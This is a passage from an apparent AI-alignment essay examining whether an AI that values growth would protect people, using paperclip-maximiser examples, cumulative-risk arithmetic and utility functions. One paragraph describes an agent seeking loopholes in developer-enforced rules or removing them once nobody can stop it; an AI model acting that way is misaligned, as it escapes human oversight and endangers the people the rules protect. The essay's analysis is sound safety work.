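However, this protection depends on who counts. If the AI ran as 999,000 copies and each copy counted as much as a villager, the villagers' combined share would fall to 0.1 percent. Limiting new claimants would help, as would guaranteeing a minimum for those already alive. These rules would protect the villagers much more than the value of growth does, but the choice of value still matters. If the AI's aim were for everyone to have as many paperclips as possible, equal shares could leave the villagers with plenty of paperclips but no food. Growth in Dewey's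 sense at least requires them to be alive and able to learn.

### Limits that growth can't outweigh

Growth is hard to use as a limit on an agent, whether the agent values it as a means or as a final goal. If growth is only a means, the agent will stop growing whenever that serves its final goal better. For example, an agent that gathers steel to make paperclips will eventually turn the steel into paperclips. If growth is the final goal, peace and cooperation are only means, and the agent will abandon them whenever conflict would make it grow faster.

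An agent that maximises a value will accept any harm in return for a large enough gain. A constraint instead rules out some actions, however large the gain. The rights in Cowen's account are close to constraints, while Goertzel says that free choice is "not an absolute commandment".

It is hard to write a constraint that protects people without making the agent useless. If the agent may never do anything that raises anyone's risk of death, it can't deliver groceries, because its van might hit someone. If it may ignore small risks, they can add up. An agent that exposed a village to a 1 in 10,000 risk of destruction every day would have about a 31 percent chance of destroying it within ten years. The constraint would have to limit the total risk over time, and the agent would still have to estimate that risk honestly.

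The constraint must also cover economic displacement. An agent that may not murder, torture or abuse anyone could still buy all the farmland and leave people unable to afford food. Even a right to property might not be enough, since villagers could sell their fields at a good price and later find nowhere to buy food. To be protected from displacement, they would need a lasting claim to some land and energy, or to an income that kept up with the price of food.

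The agent also needs a reason to keep the constraint. If growth is its only final goal and the constraint is a rule that its developers enforce, it has a reason to look for loopholes, or to remove the rule once nobody can stop it. If the agent cares about the rule for its own sake, it has a reason to preserve the rule, as it would any other final goal. Either way, valuing growth adds no protection, and an agent that wanted paperclips but would never violate these rights would be just as safe.

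### Growth as one value among several

People who value growth usually value other things too. A parent may want a business to grow but still close it on a child's birthday. An agent with several values might also leave people alone, depending on how it balances those values.

Suppose that the agent controls all the resources, keeps a share A for its own growth and leaves a share P to people. It cares about people's share only a thousandth as much as its own. If it maximises

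A + 0.001P,

it leaves people nothing, because every unit does more good by its standards when it keeps it. If it maximises

ln A + 0.001 ln P,

it leaves them about 0.1 percent. This is more than two million times what it would give up by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The agent cares equally little about people in both cases. They survive in the second because a little more growth matters less and less to it as it grows, while people's last resources become more and more valuable.

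People are protected here because the agent cares about them at all and because its desire for anything else has diminishing returns. Growth again isn't what protects them, since they would still get their 0.1 percent if A were the share that the agent turned into paperclips. An agent that thinks it can never have enough growth, as several advocates of growth do, may lack the second protection.

Growth can affect how an agent treats people if the agent wants them to grow. An agent that wanted only to keep people alive could store them in a shelter with enough food. One that also wanted them to go on learning, in Dewey's sense, would have a reason to give them schools, tools and some control over their own lives. The agent would already have to care about people, but growth would give it a better idea of what to do for them.
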